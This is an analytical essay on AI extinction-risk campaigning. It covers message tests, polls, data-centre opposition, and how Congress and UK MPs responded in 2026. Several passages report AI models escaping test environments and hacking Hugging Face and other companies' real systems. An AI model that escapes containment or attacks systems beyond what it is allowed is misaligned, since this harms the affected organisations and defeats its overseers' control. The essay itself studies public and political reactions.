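Because the top harm scored exactly 100, the index probably expresses each result relative to the strongest message, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. Such an index can make small differences look large. As an invented example, suppose people rated their willingness to act at 4.0 out of 7 with no message, 4.07 after reading about extinction and 4.5 after reading about the environment. If the researchers counted only the gain over no message and set the largest gain at 100, extinction would score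 14, though the two groups would differ by less than half a point. The order of the harms is therefore more informative than the distance between them.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. That is better evidence than a stated intention, and it shows that many people will act when offered an easy way to do so. But the total includes everyone in the trial, whichever harm they read about, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading about extinction. The petition also asked for regulation, not a ban, and signing it took far less effort than going to a meeting.

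People can also be wrong about what will move them. In research described by the London School of Economics, people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about the climate. When Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) tested the messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told readers what to do worked better. So messages about extinction might do better or worse in a real campaign than they do in surveys.

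Real behaviour provides one exception to the rankings. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 100 people a week volunteered for PauseAI, which talks openly about extinction. That was twice as many as before. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that 681 people signed up in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some of them probably came because of the protests PauseAI held in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Still, the news that week was about extinction, and the recruits joined an organisation that campaigns on it.

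The trial and the sign-up figures can both be right, because the trial measures the average reader's response, while a volunteer organisation needs a few very committed people. For example, if a warning about data centres got 300 of 1,000 people to sign a petition and none to volunteer, while a warning about extinction got 100 signatures and ten volunteers, the first would win most message tests, but an organiser might prefer the second. Among ControlAI's own supporters, numbers fall steeply as the action gets harder. Miotti and colleagues count 180,000 people on the mailing list, of whom 30,000 have contacted a lawmaker and about 2,000 have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks.

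| Outcome | How researchers measured it | Result for extinction messages |
|---|---|---|
| Believing | Worry about catastrophe after reading headlines | Rises |
| Caring | Rank among other concerns about AI | Last in Seismic's survey |
| Acting, average person | Willingness to act after reading about a harm | Last in Social Change Lab's trial |
| Acting, most committed people | Weekly sign-ups at PauseAI | Rose sharply after an insider's warning |

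### What polls on a ban ask

Polls show much more support for strict rules than the message tests suggest. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a 2026 survey of 2,911 British adults, found that 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10 percent had confidence in voluntary guidelines. Few people would say they wanted weaker laws and less safety, so the 85 percent figure is weak evidence of what the public would accept. Diffusion's finding that supporters of regulation are more likely than opponents to vote should interest politicians more.

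Polls ask about a ban in different ways. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 percent of Britons favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, while 87 percent supported a milder law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

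Campaigners for restrictions paid for both surveys. Gallup, which does not campaign for restrictions, found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup's question was unusual in including a tradeoff, but "rules" could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a ban. A fairer test of support for ControlAI's policy would describe the ban and its economic and military disadvantages, then ask people whether they would still want it if China had not yet agreed.

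### The case for jobs, children and data centres

If people act on nearer harms, perhaps campaigners should start with them. Opposition to data centres best shows how far this can go. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against new data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, water and noise. They stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, 1,800 people signed a petition and the project was dropped.

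The London march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It was Britain's largest protest against AI at the time, up from a few dozen people at PauseAI's protest the summer before, but tiny by London's standards. The comparison with data centres is a little unfair, since signing a petition against one is easier than joining a march. Opponents of a data centre can also appeal to a local council, which has the power to refuse permission for the building but not for superintelligence.

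John Sherman, who now runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners have to take "side roads" to their destination. Sherman describes an Ohio family in which the father dislikes his employer's new AI policy, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, another wants to leave college for construction work, and a data centre is going up behind the school. Sherman would approach all of them about what already bothers them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks these complaints and extinction risk both arise because a few very rich executives answer to nobody.

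Earlier campaigns have started with a nearer harm. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with connecting immediate problems such as traffic pollution to a long-term danger. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online. Her father campaigned about what Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 went well beyond her case, giving a regulator broad powers over online platforms. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but ministers have kept extending it, partly because voters in every party want children protected.

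Campaigners sometimes overstate the effect of such cases. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams forced cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, and police did not arrest Williams until January 2020.

A campaign may not have to choose between current harms and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that worked with all four groups. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the escape of OpenAI's models and their attack on Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe.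 Focus groups are small, and dial reactions are weak evidence of how people will vote. But the OpenAI incident had not happened when Seismic and Social Change Lab did their research. Campaigners can now point to something AI systems did, which makes it easier to follow how chatbots could lead to catastrophe.

### Would such a movement ask for the right law?

ControlAI replies that people who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for weak laws, and the data-centre campaigns illustrate the problem. If a county refuses permission, the developer can build in the next county or abroad, and the AI company trains the same model there. A law against romantic chatbots for children would be worth having, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from automating its own research. In both cases, campaigners could win everything they asked for without much reducing the risk of extinction.

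The experiments give ControlAI some support. The economist Abel Brodeur reports that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulating it and reduced support for subsidies. But regulating energy use would push companies towards more efficient chips, which could make dangerous training runs cheaper. Hoes and Gilardi showed that warnings of extinction do not reduce concern about present harms. They did not show that concern about present harms grows into concern about extinction, which Sherman's side roads require.

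Leicht has a related worry that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints will drop extinction when legislators start bargaining. Transformer answers that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so it may need other causes to get into a bill. Both could be right. A broad movement might get audits and incident reports into law, which would help against many dangers, and then lose interest before anyone proposed a power to halt training. That would be useful progress for people who want Leicht's sequence of small laws, but it would do little for ControlAI.

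Choosing messages by testing them also reduces trust. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever turns people against AI, and cites a British study that seems to be Social Change Lab's. As an example of the damage, he says exaggerated fears held back nuclear power while coal and oil polluted the air. A group that really is worried about children can ignore Ng's criticism, but one that fears extinction and talks about children because that message tests well has the same honesty problem that ControlAI's deepfake campaign raised.

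### Why the same warning may work on an MP

Extinction could be an effective message in a meeting with an MP even if it works poorly on a leaflet. Participants in Social Change Lab's trial read a short text and then decided whether to do anything, whereas an MP in a briefing has much longer and can raise objections. People also often ignore dangers they can't do anything about. A member of the public who believes the warning has no obvious way to prevent the disaster, while an MP can put a question to a minister the same week.

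The campaign also needs a much smaller share of people to agree. ControlAI got its two debates in the House of Lords with about 100 supporters. A message that persuades only one listener in ten would fail badly in an election, but it may be enough to get a subject onto Parliament's agenda if that listener is a former defence secretary. Lawmakers also expect to think about unlikely disasters, such as wars and pandemics, as part of their job.

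But nobody has tested whether extinction works better in briefings than another subject would. An MP might sign just as readily after 45 minutes on cyberattacks. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing whether each briefing starts with extinction or a recent AI incident, as long as every briefing covered both. Even a convincing briefing leaves an MP wondering how many constituents care, and the results of the public experiments are relevant to that question.

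### Money and votes in 2026

Concerned voters can influence legislators by changing who wins elections, and the AI industry has tried to do the same with money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict regulation and is backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, but this money did not support a ban on superintelligence.

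This money can affect legislators before anyone votes. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A legislator in another state considering a similar bill could see the risk. The threat may matter more than the advertisements, since a committee can frighten hundreds of legislators by spending heavily against one.

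Two candidates who challenged the industry or its allies won primaries. Doug Fiefia won in Utah after the White House had attacked his transparency bill. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office against a planned $165 billion data centre called Project Jupiter, while residents received many flyers promising investment and well-paid careers. She won the Democratic primary in June with Bernie Sanders's endorsement. Her campaign fits the research on nearer harms, because she opposed a particular building that voters could picture. Neither candidate asked for a ban on superintelligence, so their victories don't show how voters would respond to that demand.

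Election results are a poor measure of what voters think about AI. A committee funded by AI companies can attack a candidate over taxes or immigration, and voters may never learn why it got involved. The Democrats' gains in November can't be credited to AI either, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and only months earlier very few Americans had named AI as the country's most important problem.

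## Why did legislators turn to extinction risk in September 2026?

Eight weeks before the midterm elections, dozens of members of Congress suddenly began to discuss AI as a threat to human survival. ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices for a year, AI models had hacked real companies that summer, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. In Britain, a government institute later helped persuade the prime minister that people might lose control of AI. Supporters of every strategy can therefore claim some credit, but the timing makes some claims more plausible than others.

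### From the July hack to Coxon's resignation

AI was already a security issue in Washington by June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a presidential order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to some of its newest models. The administration lifted those controls around the start of July.

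OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack a few days before 23 July, and other companies reported similar incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic's models got into three organisations' real systems during tests in outside evaluators' environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. None of these models tried to kill anyone, and a legislator could demand better containment without thinking about extinction.

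Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 3 September, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the law would have to dissolve, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban, and notes that the announcement cited the Hugging Face attack.

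*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defined superintelligence as any system that could match human abilities across a wide range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The day it was published, OpenAI released a model that its president said might already count as human-level AI, so a strict reading of the definition could have banned a product already on sale. The House bill that Casar introduced on 24 September is narrower. According to The Standard, it covers systems that surpass people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is almost the same as the European Union's, but under the bill nobody could train or modify such a model until the department was ready.

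The push for a ban was already news by 8 September. Alex Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons that day, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on the British and American bills several hours before Jacob Coxon posted anything.

That evening Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself. In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit their fears in private. Gabriel Alfour makes a similar complaint about think tanks.

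People who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. However, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times) reports that he considers current models fairly low-risk. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views.

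Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday.

### What members of Congress asked for

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's thread. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Accounts by WLRN and in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* show that many promoted something they were already working on.

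| Members | What they wanted | Under way before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Power to shut AI models down | Yes, a bill since 23 July |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause | Yes, announced on 3 September |
| John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Rules on catastrophic risks | Yes, based on a bill from 2023 |
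| Ted Lieu, Bill Foster (Democrats) | A special House committee on AI | Yes, they had met their party's leader the week before |
| Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Standards for controlling AI agents | Announced on 9 September, citing the July hack |
| Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Answers from OpenAI | New letters, but about the July hack |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | A regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation | Apparently not |
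| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress | Apparently not |

Coxon had proposed little that legislators could copy. He was hopeful that American companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might take drastic steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Of the legislators, only Sanders and Casar asked for anything comparable.

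Some members were unimpressed. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is the reaction one would expect if Trevor Levin's argument about respectability is right. But the same Democrat supported a special committee on AI so that their own staff would not have to spend time learning the subject.

Cruz said on television that the thread was highly concerning. But Coxon also faced the suspicion that campaigners face, even though he was a researcher who had just given up a job at a leading company. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

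Republican leaders resisted more firmly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race with China. President Trump had already said he was not worried about extinction. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

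### Britain's warnings in November

British politicians came to some of the same worries by another route. On 18 November the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade published *Guardrails for Growth*. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the committee found ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards. For example, officials have no legal right to examine models, companies don't have to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt unsafe development. The committee wanted a law passed in the next session of Parliament and a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training, forbid a release or suspend a service.

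Anton Leicht expects to reach a power like this only after years of smaller laws. The committee asked for it without waiting for those laws, and based much of its case on economic growth. It calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that more businesses would adopt AI if they had confidence in the safeguards. So legislators can make a strong demand without first agreeing that AI might kill everyone. However, the committee can only recommend laws, and the government decides whether to introduce them.

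The committee also heard from former employees of AI companies, who described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human involvement. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for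 global action*.

Besides drawing on the institute, Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. A cyberattack had also just forced some services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. Downing Street announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan for G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *Guardrails for Growth* had asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, and Burnham set out his main aims in 12 days.

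### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for the change make different predictions about when legislators would act, who would speak up and what they would ask for.

| Explanation | When | Who | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incidents | From late July | Members who work on security and technology | Shutdown powers, incident reports, better containment |
| Frank warnings from insiders | Within days of 8 September | A wide range, including newcomers to the subject | A slower pace or a pause |
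| Campaigners' briefings | Before July, or sooner than colleagues nobody had briefed | Members whom campaigners had met | A ban on superintelligence |
| Trusted technical institutions | When an institute gives its advice | Ministers and others who receive that advice | Testing, standards and independent checks |

The July incidents explain well what Congress asked for. Most of the proposals were about controlling or investigating AI systems that had escaped, and several sponsors named the Hugging Face attack. Lieu and Foster discussed a special committee with their leader before anyone outside Anthropic had reason to notice Coxon. But some ideas, including the main proposals in the Frontier Act, predated the incidents.

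The incidents don't explain as well why members began to talk about extinction when they did. About seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's thread without a similar rush to discuss extinction. The summer recess can't explain the delay, because the House was still in recess when its members reacted online on 9 September. After the hack, legislators seem to have worried mainly about hacking.

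### Why did Coxon succeed where others had not?

Coxon's thread fits the timing best, but Coxon was not the first insider to speak out. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton and the former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as earlier examples. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's announcement, which implies about six million views for Leike's.

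Coxon may have succeeded partly because he said directly that AI could kill everyone, and because colleagues who could still lose their jobs said he was right. His readers had also just learned that AI models could escape from a test and attack a company, which Coxon called a warning shot. The incidents probably made his warning believable and helped readers see what they had to do with extinction once he explained the link. If so, neither the incidents nor the warning would have had the same effect alone. This is only an inference from one case, since nobody can know how Congress would have reacted to Coxon without the hack.

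Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told reporters that this was the first time most politicians had heard from an AI researcher. That supports Alfour's belief that legislators mainly lack information. Cruz is a counterexample. He recalled on television that he had asked Musk a year earlier how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk had answered 10 to 20 percent. The answer shocked him, but it doesn't seem to have made the subject urgent for him.

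None of the four explanations accounts for the gap between the parties. A threat to everyone's life should have alarmed Republicans and Democrats about equally, but mostly Democrats spoke up. They had an election to win and could attack a Republican Congress for doing nothing, while Republicans would have had to contradict their president. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* also reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed to publish AI plans in those weeks. Some members were surely frightened, but electoral advantage may explain much of how loudly they said so.

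Companies were lobbying as well. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A member who called for rules that week could therefore say the industry wanted them too.

### Did briefed lawmakers act sooner?

By March, ControlAI (2026) had briefed about 17 percent of congressional offices. Suppose 50 members spoke up in September. If the briefings made no difference, eight or nine of them would probably have come from briefed offices by chance. If 20 did, the briefings may have helped, although ControlAI may have met the most interested offices first. ControlAI's page about its American work doesn't name the offices, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

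At least one member of Congress took a position well before the incidents. Hashim reported at the time, in *The AI midterms have already begun*, that Representative Don Beyer had endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. But the Future of Life Institute organised that statement, and no public evidence connects Beyer's decision to a ControlAI briefing.

The link between ControlAI and the Sanders bill is also uncertain. Miotti says ControlAI had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, so Sanders or Casar may have seen it. But ControlAI wanted to ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI in general. Sanders had been campaigning on AI for months and had already proposed a moratorium on data centres, which ControlAI does not support. Miotti himself wrote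 that Coxon's warning had woken lawmakers up. He had every reason to credit his own organisation, so this is fairly strong evidence that its briefings did not cause lawmakers' alarm in September.

Briefings had a clearer effect in Britain, where ControlAI's supporters had secured debates and proposed a shutdown power months before the hack. Other people were asking for a ban too. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour writer urged the government to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and have the AI Security Institute enforce the ban.

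Within three days of Coxon's thread, more than 70 British parliamentarians had asked for a ban, while most of the American legislators who spoke up asked for less. ControlAI's draft bill had been public since May and Sobel had just introduced it, so alarmed MPs had a specific ban to support. This suggests that the campaign influenced what MPs asked for, even if other events determined the timing. The result also fits John Kingdon's advice to have a policy ready before an opportunity arrives. But Britain has fewer large AI companies to protect, and its politicians don't answer to President Trump, so briefings can't explain the whole difference.

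### How much did the institute matter?

Technical institutions played little visible part in Congress's reaction. The American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press, 2026). A larger American institute might have given worried members a source they trusted, but it would still have worked for an administration that rejected their worries.

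Burnham's response fits this explanation better. He asked for openness, independent checks and international standards, much as you would expect from someone advised by people who test AI models. The timing is harder to explain. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February the institute had found the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in less than five months. The government already knew this in September, when it rejected both Sobel's ban and a shutdown power. By the end of November it had also seen the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, heard from company leaders, and read the institute's new judgement that self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months. Burnham called the rise in AI's prominence since he took office in July "unbelievable", so the institute was advising a prime minister who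 already had other reasons to listen.

The institute did let Burnham quote the government's own scientists, whom opponents would find harder to dismiss than a campaign group like ControlAI. This is the strongest evidence from these months for building respected institutions first. The passages he quoted warned of a loss of control and significant harm, which is milder than Coxon's language, but they were still alarming enough for him to put the subject at the top of Britain's G20 agenda.

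### Attention without a law

The House returned on 14 September with only four working days left before the midterms, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. By the 16th, Everett and Gold saw almost no chance left of a law before the midterms (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

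When Sanders introduced the ban on 23 September, researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar but called for a more measured approach, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The more radical bill gave the Alliance a chance to look moderate but didn't help it get a law. The Senate sent the ban to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The same month, Trump and the heads of six companies signed their voluntary accord, which AP reports relied largely on measures such as internal and outside safety audits.

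Members of both parties have kept working on AI since the midterms. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters angry about electricity bills could have given that answer, so the figure is a poor measure of concern about extinction. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Beyer, Moran and the Democrat George Whitesides. They plan to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system goes wrong. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

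By early December, Congress seemed closest to agreement on a different AI issue, the export of advanced chips to China. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The restrictions might slow the development of superintelligence in China, but they gained support because of the spying scandal. Legislators could vote for them without believing in extinction risk.

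Since September, some legislators have moved closer to Coxon's fear of AI that improves itself. Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place. Representative Lori Trahan wants to add disclosure and audits of self-improving AI to the Frontier Act, and Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban self-improving AI. They could have taken this concern from Coxon's thread, from ControlAI's draft bill, which had already proposed making the deliberate automation of AI research a crime, or from AI companies, which were openly describing how much of their own research AI now did. Nobody can tell which of these persuaded them without an account from the sponsors or their staff.
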